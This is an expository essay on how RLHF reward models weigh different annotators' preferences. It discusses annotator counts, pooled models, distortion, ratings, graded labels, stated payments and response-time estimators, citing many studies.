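Companies rarely plan these numbers with fairness in mind. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that about 30 "select" workers regularly received the high-priority tasks for its dataset. The company had hired roughly half of them through the freelancing site Upwork and the rest through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a given week, or about four to six times as many per person. They tended to take on more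 work, and their pay per task encouraged quicker conversations. If the two halves had different preferences, the method of payment affected how much each half's preferences counted in the reward model.

Small groups of annotators can produce very large datasets. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) reports that 53 workers made the 92,900 training comparisons in a collection of judgments about summaries of Reddit posts, an average of about 1,750 each. On public voting sites, by contrast, many people each contribute a little. On *3D Arena* (2025), where visitors vote between computer-generated 3D objects, 8,096 users had cast 123,243 votes. Its developers saw no sign that a few "super voters" dominated the voting. Still, the 3.7% of users with more than 50 votes must have cast at least 12% of the total, while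 the 62% with ten votes or fewer cast at most 40%.

The obvious correction is to divide the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its annotator made. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses this kind of weighting for a summary statistic, averaging first within each annotator and then across annotators. In every category, the result differed by less than one point from an average that counted each pair equally. The weighting seems to matter little for that statistic, but a reward model could be more sensitive to it. In Nadia and Paul's case, the number of comparisons each made determined whether the model rewarded humor.

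Equalizing the counts requires knowing who made each choice, and many datasets don't record that. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that Nvidia's HelpSteer2 provides only aggregated scores, with no annotator identity. In PRISM, each conversation has one participant, so no two annotators judge the same item. *Whose Gold?* therefore uses MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs but ranked six language models identically. Six is a small number of models, however, and an equally large disturbance would change a ranking of ten with a probability of 0.86.

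Newer datasets give developers more data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, in which the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, and at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. The paper presents the additional data per person as useful for personalization. That data would also help a developer of a single model find out how much weight each person has in it.

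### Which pairs they see

An annotator who never judges two responses that differ in humor does not affect the coefficient for humor, even if everyone judges the same number of comparisons. Besides its select workers, Anthropic had a second group that mainly did red-teaming, or trying to provoke a language model into harmful behavior. A reward model fitted to both groups' comparisons would rely on the second group mostly for judgments about harmful requests and on the first for almost everything else.

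The mix of response pairs affects the ranking even when everyone sees the same mix. Halpern and colleagues explain that a pooled fit with a separate, unconstrained reward for each response ranks responses by their average chance of beating a response drawn from the comparison data, which is a form of the Borda count. Responses that appear often in the data therefore strongly affect the other responses' scores.

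Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct a case in which a pooled reward model goes badly wrong. In a numerical version of that case, a user asks how to boil an egg, and the possible responses are a full recipe, a one-line answer and a joke. Out of 100 people, 97 value the recipe at 5, the one-line answer at 1 and the joke at 0. The other three value the joke at 5 and everything else at 0. The average utility is 0.97 for the one-line answer and 0.15 for the joke. In a direct comparison, the one-line answer wins 71% of the time.

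Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons in the dataset include the recipe. The joke beats the recipe 3.6% of the time, mostly because of its three admirers. The one-line answer beats the recipe only 3.2% of the time, because even people who like the one-line answer prefer the recipe. The pooled model therefore gives the joke a reward about 0.12 higher than the one-line answer's. This does no harm if the language model can write the recipe, which has by far the highest reward. But if the starting model almost never writes recipes, the penalty for moving away from that model keeps recipes rare, and training mainly shifts probability from the one-line answer to the joke.

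Gölz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, losses of this kind can grow exponentially with how decisively people choose, and can grow without limit if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. The exponential case requires a response that is very common in the comparisons but extremely rare in the starting model's output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the losses can get when the two distributions match.

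### Experiments with groups that disagree

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise responses of 20–35 words, another preferred detailed responses of 60–90 words, and the third preferred technical, formal responses of medium length. The raters followed their group's preference 80–85% of the time. Each judged 15–18 prompts, giving 971 comparisons in total.

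A pooled reward model correctly predicted the choices of held-out raters 46.9% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. Its accuracy was 56.2% for the best-served group and about 40% for each of the other two. The researchers used an algorithm to sort the raters into three clusters and fitted a separate reward model to each. Overall accuracy rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 points to 9.6.

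Low pooled accuracy is to be expected when a third of the raters want shorter answers and another third want longer ones, because their comparisons pull the same coefficients in opposite directions and no single reward can predict both groups. Gopinadh and colleagues explain the gap between groups by saying that the majority dominated, and they call the best-served group the majority. The experiment doesn't support this explanation, because all three groups were the same size and supplied roughly the same number of comparisons. The test was also small, since holding out a quarter of the raters leaves about 80 comparisons per group, and with so few, an accuracy figure can easily be off by five or six points by chance.

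Shashidhar and colleagues tried clustering 21 real annotators who had judged Reddit summaries. The pooled model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and separate models for two clusters did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. All three did barely better than chance, so the results are weak evidence about how much these workers disagreed or how much pooling hurt them.

### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

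A better way of fitting the model can't fully solve the problem if each person contributes only one comparison. In the first example, 51.2% of choices went to the first response. The same figure would result if all 100 people preferred the first response by 0.05. Average utility favors the second response in the first example and the first response in this alternative, but a dataset with one choice per person looks the same in both cases, however many people take part.

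Halpern and colleagues trace this to the curve of the logistic function. If the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with the utility difference, we could calculate the average difference from the average choice. Because the curve flattens, a response's win rate in a population depends on both how many people prefer it and how strongly they do, and we can't separate the two using the win rate alone.

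Gölz and colleagues show how far this ambiguity can lower average utility. Suppose that, among many responses, a fifth of people value response A at 5 and all the others at 0, while the remaining four fifths value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.5. A's average utility is 1.0, and every other response has an average of 0.4. Yet A beats each of the others almost exactly half of the time, because the first group chooses A nearly every time, while the larger group chooses the other response only somewhat more often than A. A tiny change in the size of the groups would make the tie exact. The other responses also tie with one another, so every comparison would then look like a coin toss, and no method could do better than guess which response is A.

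Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a shared scale and that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If people choose their worst response over their best one 1% of the time, any method that sees one comparison per person must have a distortion of at least 2.34 in some cases with many responses. Nash learning from human feedback attains this bound. It looks for a language model that no other permitted model would beat in more than half of comparisons. A pooled reward model has weaker guarantees, even without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. By their formula, its distortion could be as high as 5.5, which would mean less than a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

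Having each person judge two pairs helps if the developer records who made each choice. Suppose everyone compares A with B and A with C, and the errors in the two choices are independent. Almost all of A's admirers pick it both times, so A wins both comparisons 31% of the time. Any other response wins both of its comparisons 25% of the time, as expected by chance. The developer can therefore tell A apart from the others, although each response still wins 50% of its individual comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of people in the population, and they mention response times as another possible source of information.

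Standard pooled training doesn't benefit from more comparisons per person, because it ignores which choices came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound still applies to it, and to Nash learning, no matter how many comparisons each person makes. To use the information about who made which choices, a developer has to model individuals. One approach, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on, is low-rank reward modeling. It learns a few shared reward functions and combines them into a compact personal reward model for each annotator, so a handful of comparisons per person may be enough. The developer then has separate rewards again and has to decide how to put them on one scale.

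### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a method that works with anonymous comparisons if people's preferences are distributed in a convenient way. Ordinary training penalizes a reward model more heavily the more confidently it predicts the wrong choice. Their *sign estimator* only counts wrong predictions. It looks for the reward function that minimizes

−average of y · sign(r(x_1) − r(x_2))

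where y is 1 if the annotator chose x_1 and −1 if the annotator chose x_2. For each pair, the best strategy is to give the higher reward to whichever response most people choose, so far as a single reward function can do this for all pairs at once. Counts change in jumps, which makes them hard to minimize, so in practice the researchers replace the sign with a smooth curve that they make steeper as training proceeds.

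For majority choices to reveal average utility, the distribution of utilities must be symmetric around its average. If the average utility difference between two responses is t, then for every person with a difference of t + e there must be another with a difference of t − e. Their chances of choosing the first response add up to more than 1 exactly when t + e > −(t − e), which simplifies to t > 0. Each such pair therefore chooses the response with the higher average utility more than half the time on average, and so does the whole population.

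Nadia and Paul satisfy this condition, as any two equally common types do. When they compare two responses, the majority favors the more detailed one, and the differences in humor cancel. The sign estimator would recover their average coefficients, 1 for detail and 0 for humor, up to scale, whereas the pooled model gave humor a positive coefficient.

The 70 people and the 30 don't satisfy the symmetry assumption. Most of them choose the first response, so the sign estimator picks it too, which is the same mistake that Aouad and colleagues use to motivate their method. The assumption holds in standard economic models where people's coefficients follow a normal distribution. It is less plausible when a response is slightly convenient for most users but dangerous for a few, which is when strength of preference matters most.

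Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated personas, each based on one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini a summary of these answers and asked how likely that person would be to prefer one response over the other, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted a separate list of coefficients to each persona's probabilities and treated the average of the 200 lists as the truth. Then they generated individual choices and tried to recover the average from them.

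| | Pooled model | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between estimated and true average coefficients | 63° | 42° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Angle, with the variance between personas scaled up 12 times | 74° | 50° |
| Pairs ranked differently, same scaling | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The improvement is substantial, especially since nothing forced the personas' preferences to be symmetric. The sign estimator also did better than an algorithm that sorted the personas into two, three or five clusters and used information about who made each choice. But an angle of 42° is still large, and the method learns slowly. Its theoretical error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data.

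The benchmark itself depends on an interpersonal comparison. Aouad and colleagues treat everyone's choices as equally noisy, so each persona's "true" coefficients are in units of choice noise. If GPT-4o-mini gives one persona a 95% chance of preferring a response and another a 73% chance of preferring the alternative, the first preference counts as three times as strong. The difference might reflect how much the two people care, or how much their survey answers happened to reveal about their taste in chatbot responses. The researchers define the truth as the average of these separately fitted rewards, which gives the most decisive personas the most weight.

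The same ambiguity affects Nadia and Paul. Suppose Nadia's real coefficients are 1 for detail and −0.5 for humor, half of what they seemed, and she chooses with half of Paul's noise. Her choices are the same as before, so the sign estimator still gives humor an average weight of zero. But their average coefficients are now 0.5 for detail and 0.25 for humor, so humor should get half the weight of detail. The pooled model gave it almost a quarter, which is closer than the sign estimator's zero.

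## Ratings and willingness to pay as measures of intensity

Nadia's choices would look the same if she cared half as much as she seemed to and chose with half the noise. To tell these cases apart, a developer could ask annotators how much better one response is than another. Annotators could answer with a rating for each response, a label such as "slightly better", or the amount of money they would pay for the improvement.

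A developer might want to draw three conclusions from ratings. If Ines rates three responses to a prompt 9, 5 and 3, she may prefer the first to the second twice as strongly as she prefers the second to the third. If she also rates two responses to a recipe request 4 points apart, that preference may be as strong as her preference between the first two responses to the earlier prompt. If Tom rates two responses 4 points apart, his preference may be as strong as hers. Adding up people's ratings requires the conclusion about Tom, which doesn't follow from anything about Ines alone.

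### Steps on a rating scale

Annotators using a rating scale may treat the step from 1 to 2 as larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025, *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*) tested how evenly people space their answers, using 1,127 participants in Britain and the United States. Each person rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had meant the eleven possible answers to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur scored the unevenness of each person's steps from 0 (all equal) to 1 (a single step covers the whole range). The average was 0.17, which they call "only mildly non-linear". On an 11-point scale, though, a score of 0.17 means that the standard deviation of the steps is about half the average step, so one of a person's steps can easily be twice as large as another.

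Kaiser and Lepinteur also reanalyzed more than 40,000 published estimates based on rating scales. Allowing for uneven steps between points on the scale seldom changed the direction of a result but often changed the relative size of two effects, such as how much income would make up for losing a job. Reward models depend on such relative sizes, for example when they trade accuracy against tone.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that whole-number ratings can even reverse one person's preference between two language models. Suppose every response from one model is worth 3.4 to an annotator, while the other model's responses are worth 2.6 or 3.6 equally often. The first model is better on average, by 3.4 to 3.1. But if the annotator rounds to the nearest whole number, the second model gets the higher average rating, by 3.5 to 3. This can happen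 only when the models' true averages are less than a point apart, as they often are when a developer compares two versions of the same model. A continuous scale avoids the problem because the annotator doesn't have to round.

### The same response on another day

In PRISM, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports this extreme case along with more typical figures. In 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, their ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

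Random errors would partly cancel over many prompts, but these errors may not be purely random. In the second dataset, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half.

Ratings may also depend on what else an annotator has seen. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) mentions a psychological theory that people's ratings depend on the range of things they judge and how often each kind appears. On this theory, someone who has mostly read gibberish might give a dull but sensible answer a 9, and someone who has mostly read polished answers might give it a 4. Annotators would then be normalizing their ratings, each against the answers they had seen, before the developer received them.

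### Why a shared scale is not a common unit

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that giving everyone the same scale doesn't make them use it alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, one annotator might score everything between 0 and 10 and another might score everything between 90 and 100. If both rate the same responses, this difference can't change which response has the highest total, because the generous annotator adds about 90 points to every response. If they rate different responses, the ones the generous annotator happened to rate look better. Differences in spread matter in either case, because an annotator who uses the whole scale has ten times the influence of one who stays between 45 and 55.

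Experts differ in both their average rating and how widely they spread their ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting rate works from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Part of this variation may come from the paintings, because each group of five experts judged a different set of 50. Suppose the experts with the lowest and highest shares of extreme scores both averaged 3. The first expert's standard deviation would be at most 1.14 and the second's at least 1.8, so the second would have at least about 1.6 times as much weight in a sum of ratings.

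The same experts agreed more about the order of the paintings when they compared them in pairs (0.80 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement) than when they rated them (0.70). Using ratings to measure intensity may therefore make the information about order less reliable.

Statisticians have a standard correction for strict and lenient raters, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply to judgments of hate speech. For a single survey question, their model can be written as

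log(P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)) = θ − a_i − t_k

where θ is how hateful the comment is, a_i is the strictness of rater i, and t_k is how hard it is to move from rating k − 1 to rating k. Estimating a_i removes the advantage of comments that happened to go to severe judges. However, the model has no term for how widely a rater spreads their scores. It also gives each comment one value of θ for everyone, and a one-point increase in θ shifts every rater's log-odds by the same amount. This amounts to assuming that all raters are equally noisy and are trying to measure the same thing. If annotators instead report how much they like a response, someone who is easy to please and someone who merely favors high numbers would get the same a_i.

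Dividing each annotator's ratings by their standard deviation would equalize the spread, but Benjamin and colleagues object that this confuses differences in how people use a scale with real differences between people. An annotator whose ratings all lie between 45 and 55 may be cautious with numbers or may not care much which response they get.

### Graded comparisons and margins

Annotators can also report intensity while comparing two responses. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had them label the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Its engineers turned each label into a margin m and subtracted it inside the usual penalty:

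penalty = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

where σ is the logistic function. In one version, m was 3, 2, 1 or 0. Suppose the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's. If the annotator found it negligibly better, the penalty is 0.13. If the annotator found it significantly better, the penalty is 1.31, and it falls to 0.13 only when the reward gap reaches 5. Margins made Meta's reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, but they also pushed rewards toward two extremes. According to Lambert's textbook on RLHF, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale, and most developers still record only which response won.

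*HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia (2024), instead multiplied the penalty by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The resulting reward model scored 92.7% on a standard benchmark, compared with 91.5% for both the ordinary penalty and the margin. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the same method.

Under this rule, one "much better" comparison counts as three "slightly better" comparisons. This can correct a pooled model that underweights strong preferences. In the example of 70 people against 30, the first response narrowly won even though the minority cared ten times as much. Members of the majority picked it only 73% of the time. If they called every choice "slightly better" and the minority called every choice "much better", the weighted choices would total 51.2 for the first response (73.1% of 70) and 108.8 for the second (the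 other 26.9% of 70, plus 30 × 3). The second response's reward would then be higher by ln(108.8/51.2), or about 0.75. However, the result would be the same if the minority cared no more than the majority and just used stronger words.

Wang and colleagues discarded much of this information when they prepared their labels. Three to five annotators judged most pairs. The researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. They then dropped pairs where even these three labels differed too widely or averaged about zero. Suppose three annotators find the first response slightly better and two find the second much better. The procedure keeps the three matching labels and drops the two strong objections, so the model learns that the first response is slightly better. This filtering raised a measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88. The filtering makes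 sense if the dissenters misread the responses, but not if the finished model has to serve all five people.

The multipliers 1, 2 and 3 are also arbitrary. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead estimate from the data how large a reward gap each label stands for. If "much better" begins at a gap of t, and an annotator has noise s, the chance that the annotator calls a response much better is

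σ((gap − t) / s)

Their version sets s to 1 and fits the boundaries between labels together with the rewards. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the label to within one step 72.5% of the time. The best of three earlier methods did so 48.7% of the time, even after the researchers fitted boundaries to its rewards. The overall scale still depends on a penalty that the engineer chooses, as it does with annotators whose answers never vary. Here the penalty is on large boundaries.

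Afsharrad and colleagues use the same boundaries for everyone. Suppose Ines has a gap of 2 and noise of 1, and Tom has a gap of 4 and noise of 2. Both choose their preferred response 88% of the time. If "much better" begins at a gap of 3 for both, Ines uses the label 27% of the time and Tom uses it 62% of the time, which reveals that he cares more. But if Tom reserves the label for gaps above 6, he also uses it 27% of the time, and his answers again look just like hers. Graded labels can therefore replace the assumption that people are equally noisy with the assumption that they mean the same thing by "much better". The second assumption may be reasonable for contractors who have studied the same guidelines and examples, but is harder to defend for users from 75 countries.

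*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) asks annotators which of two preferences is stronger instead of asking for numerical strength labels. Someone who answers many such questions can rank the strength of their own preferences across prompts, but the answers wouldn't show how those strengths compare with anyone else's. The instructions for language models that act as annotators define a stronger preference as one where the chosen response is "clearly better", but correcting a misspelling can be as clear an improvement as correcting a drug dose, even though it matters less.

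### What people say they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum use money to measure the strength of preferences. Their impossibility theorem is that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred model. They prove it with two language models that differ on only two prompts, with each model better on one of them. Two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Their comparisons are identical, so any such algorithm gives both developers the same model, and one of them gets the one they like less.

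Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators for the most they would happily pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. If the answer is w, the penalty for a reward model is

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

When willingness to pay measures intensity, an improvement worth $5 counts as much as five improvements worth $1 each. This assumes that utility rises linearly with money, which is plausible for one person and small sums.

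Five annotators supplied more than 25,000 judgments, and they said that naming an amount took only 6–10% longer than choosing. Whitfill and Slocum trained one language model on the amounts and another on the choices alone. On new pairs, the first model's squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower than the second's. This shows that the amounts were more than random noise, but it is weaker evidence that they measure intensity, because only the first model was trained to predict amounts.

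A smaller experiment gives better evidence that one person's amounts are consistent across prompts. Annotators compared two models that differed on three prompts. They named an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. A method that used the amounts favored the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and a method that used only their choices did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and the one using the amounts was right in 92% of those. Some annotators may have reached their overall judgment by adding up the amounts they had just given, which would make the method look better than it is.

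The researchers also trained full-size language models on the real data.

| | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response, all pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

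Training on amounts hardly changed how often the model favored the preferred response. The model did somewhat better on substance and considerably worse on style, which is what a developer should want if substance matters more. In a simulation where the labels were exact reward differences, average reward was 50% higher, a much larger gain. The simulation shows that knowing the strength of preferences is valuable, but it doesn't test whether people can report that strength.

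### From one developer to five annotators

Whitfill and Slocum divide each of their five annotators' amounts by that annotator's standard deviation before combining them. They justify this by proving that multiplying all of a developer's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which models the developer prefers. But this theorem is about a single developer's preferences. Dividing five people's amounts by different constants changes the tradeoffs between those people, just as doubling Tom's utilities did.

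Suppose two annotators judge the same pairs, and one offers $1 and $3 where the other offers $10 and $30. Dividing each annotator's offers by their standard deviation makes the two sets identical. The second annotator may care more, be richer, or just be more generous with hypothetical money, but the division removes the difference in every case. This is variance normalization, which can be defended as giving everyone an equal say but can't show whose preferences are stronger. The result also depends on which pairs each annotator judges. In the training data, only one annotator judged each pair, so someone who happened to see many serious errors would have a larger standard deviation, and each of their dollars would count for less.

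People did not have to pay the amounts they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and actual payments. Overstating every amount by the same factor would be harmless if all the amounts came from one person. But if a developer adds up raw amounts from several people, anyone who overstates gains influence, even unintentionally.

### Money as a common unit

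Real payments would discourage empty claims, but they still wouldn't put people's utilities on one scale. The most a person would pay for a small improvement is roughly

payment = utility gain / utility of a dollar

A dollar means less to a rich person, so a rich person will pay more for the same gain in utility. Suppose Maya is rich and can easily pay $50 for a slightly shorter answer that leaves out a warning about kidney disease. Joel badly needs the warning but can spare only $40. If the developer adds up payments, the response without the warning wins. Measuring utility in payments divides each person's gain by the utility of a dollar to them, which gives richer people more influence, just as dividing by choice noise gave more influence to people who choose more consistently.

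Adding up raw payments has a traditional defense that does not require comparing utilities. If Maya paid Joel $45 in exchange for the shorter answer, both might be better off. But Maya would actually have to pay him. If a developer only records the amounts, Joel gets neither the warning nor the $45. He might also refuse the deal, because the least he would accept to go without the warning may be far more than the most he can afford to pay for it.

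A developer could try to correct for income. Suppose someone who earns $200,000 a year would pay $2.50 for a formal tone, and someone who earns $20,000 would pay 10 cents for a plain one. If the utility of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, 10 cents is worth as much to the second person as $1 is to the first, and the formal tone wins. If the utility of a dollar is inversely proportional to the square of income, the 10 cents is worth as much as $10, and the plain tone wins. People's choices between gambles might show how quickly a dollar loses value for each of them as they get richer. But the correction also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to two people with the same income, and those choices wouldn't show that.

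Another option is to give everyone the same imaginary budget. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying fixed budgets in future work. With 100 tokens to spread over many prompts, Joel could put 90 on medical questions and the rest on everything else. This keeps the differences in how much he cares about each topic and removes the advantage of wealth. But it is also another normalization, because if everyone spends the whole budget, each person's stated gains add up to the same total, however much the language model matters to them overall.

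### Anchoring people to the same responses

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose fixing both ends of the scale with shared examples. They build on a 2003 result by Craig Boutilier, which supports averaging different people's utilities if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and on the value of each. In translation, for example, a developer could show every annotator one correct and one badly wrong translation, worth 100 and 0. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky don't think this works for open-ended tasks such as writing stories, because people don't agree on a single best story.

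Fixing the ends of the scale at 0 and 100 is range normalization with the two extremes chosen in advance. This stops an annotator's range from depending on which responses they happened to see. But even where people agree on the best and worst responses, the method assumes that the difference between them matters equally to everyone. Maya and Joel may both put an accurate answer about painkillers first and a dangerous one last, but only Joel is likely to be poisoned, so the difference matters more to him.

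A single reference is riskier. For some of their data, Whitfill and Slocum assigned a reference improvement a value of 1 and asked annotators to value other improvements relative to it. If the reference is a corrected misspelling, a copy editor who hates misspellings might say that a clearer explanation is worth 2, while a reader who is still learning English and hardly notices them might say 50. The learner then has far more influence. That may be the right result, but it happens only because the learner cares so little about the reference. For an annotator who doesn't care about misspellings at all, no number would be high enough.

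People may also ignore the references. Zhao and colleagues kept example paintings for each score from 1 to 5 available to their experts in a side panel, yet the share of extreme scores still ranged from 10% to 81%. For the final scores, the researchers ordered the paintings by the experts' comparisons and set the scale using paintings whose ratings differed least between experts. They acknowledge that the resulting scale reflects this panel's agreement and isn't universal. Choosing reference responses this way would leave out the ones people disagree about most.

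Benjamin and colleagues asked 3,358 people reference questions that nobody has a stake in and that have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Apart from random errors, each person's answers were close to a linear function of any other person's. Two numbers per person, how high they tend to answer and how much of the scale they use, therefore described most of the differences. When people answered again about seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in how much of the scale they used persisted.

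Adjusting an annotator's ratings of responses by how they rate circles is more promising than dividing by a standard deviation. If an annotator uses the whole scale for circles but rates all responses between 45 and 55, the developer has some reason to think that the responses matter little to that annotator. The correction assumes that people use the scale the same way for responses as for circles, but Benjamin and colleagues estimate that only about three fifths of the variation in scale use carries over from one topic to another. Short descriptions of imaginary people's lives would be closer to the subject than circles, but the economist Angus Deaton and others have objected that readers differ in empathy and fill in missing details from their own circumstances.

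Even perfectly corrected ratings would only show where a response falls between the worst and best responses an annotator can imagine. For Joel, that range might run from poisoning to safe pain relief, and for Maya, from a tedious answer to a brisk one. The strongest evidence that Joel has more at stake is his kidney disease, which a developer could learn about by asking for his medical history instead of a rating.

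## Response times as a measure of intensity

A website can record how long each choice took without asking the annotator anything extra, whereas ratings and payments depend on what annotators report. People tend to choose quickly when one option is clearly better for them and slowly when they are almost indifferent, so response times might show who cares more even when two people make the same choices.

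### Evidence, noise and a threshold

The usual account of how long people take to choose is the *drift-diffusion model*, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. Suppose Ines is choosing between a direct answer and a hedged one. As she thinks, she accumulates evidence, starting from zero. The evidence moves at a steady speed v, which equals her utility for the direct answer minus her utility for the hedged one. Random noise also pushes it up and down, and after a time t the noise alone has a standard deviation of √t. Ines picks the direct answer if the evidence reaches a threshold b, and the hedged answer if it reaches −b first. Cautious people have high thresholds. The model implies that

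P(direct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

average time = (b/v) · tanh(bv)

where tanh(bv) is the chance of picking the direct answer minus the chance of picking the hedged one.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward difference of 2bv. Choices therefore identify only the product of b and v, so a cautious person with a weak preference can have the same choice probabilities as a hasty person with a strong one.

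| | v | b | Picks the preferred response | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, cautious | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| In between | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Strong preference, hasty | 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.19 |

The first person takes 16 times as long as the third. The choices give bv, and tanh(bv) is 0.76 for all three people. Dividing 0.76 by a person's average time gives v/b, and multiplying that by bv gives v².

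Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, build an estimator on this ratio. They tested it on people's choices between a small sum now and a larger one later. After fitting the model to 100 of a participant's choices, they predicted 40 others with an average error rate of 6%, lower than that of a model fitted to choices alone. This is good evidence that response times help to describe one person's preferences, at least when the options are as simple as two sums of money.

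### One anonymous choice per person

When each annotator makes only one choice, we can't compute an average response time for each person. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) show how to still estimate the population's average utility difference, which can't be estimated from anonymous choices alone. They score each choice as 1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight w(t) that depends on the response time t. They look for weights that make the average weighted choice equal the utility difference v, for every possible v.

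In the drift-diffusion model, the time a person takes on a pair is independent of which response they pick. The average weighted choice is therefore tanh(bv) times the average weight, so the average weight has to be v/tanh(bv). For each threshold, exactly one smooth function achieves this:

w(t) = Σ (c_k²/t − 1) · e^(−c_k²/2t) / Σ (−1)^k · c_k · e^(−c_k²/2t)

where c_k = (2k + 1)b and both sums run over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With a threshold of 1, a choice made at time 0.25 gets a weight of 3. The weight is about 1 at time 0.5, 0.16 at time 1 and 0.004 at time 2, so slow choices hardly count.

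In the earlier example, 70 people preferred the first response by 1 and 30 preferred the second by 10, but the pooled model narrowly favored the first. A threshold of one half reproduces those choice probabilities. The majority then take 0.23 units of time on average, and the minority take 0.05. Their average weights are 2.2 and 10 respectively, and the weighted choices average −2.3, which is the correct difference. If the minority's gap were 1,000 instead of 10, their choices would barely change, but their average time would fall to 0.0005.

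The weights depend on the threshold b, which the developer doesn't know. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest answers. In the first moments of a decision, noise moves the evidence much more than drift does, so the rarity of very fast answers depends mainly on the distance to the threshold. They average e^(−λt) over all recorded times, with λ large so that only fast answers contribute much. As λ grows, minus the logarithm of this average, divided by √(2λ), approaches b. Combining the results for λ and 4λ removes most of the remaining error. But λ can grow only slowly as data accumulates. In their experiments it is 28 for 10,000 answers and 51 for a million, so a hundred times as much data only about halves the systematic error in the threshold.

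They prove that, with enough data, the estimated average utility difference converges to the true one, even if each person makes only one anonymous choice. If utility is a linear function of a response's features, the estimated coefficients also converge to the population's average coefficients. Distortion, Gölz and colleagues' measure of lost average utility, then falls to 1, its best possible value. Without response times, no method can guarantee this from one anonymous choice per person.

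### Tests on simulated and real choices

Echenique and colleagues first simulated people who followed the drift-diffusion model with a shared threshold of 1.25. In one test, utility differences were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, with an average of 0.25. As the number of people grows, an estimate from choices alone settles near 0.22, even if the researcher knows the threshold. The new estimator's error kept shrinking as the sample grew to a million, and also in tests with four features and up to ten million choices. These tests confirm the mathematics but can't show whether annotators behave like the simulated people.

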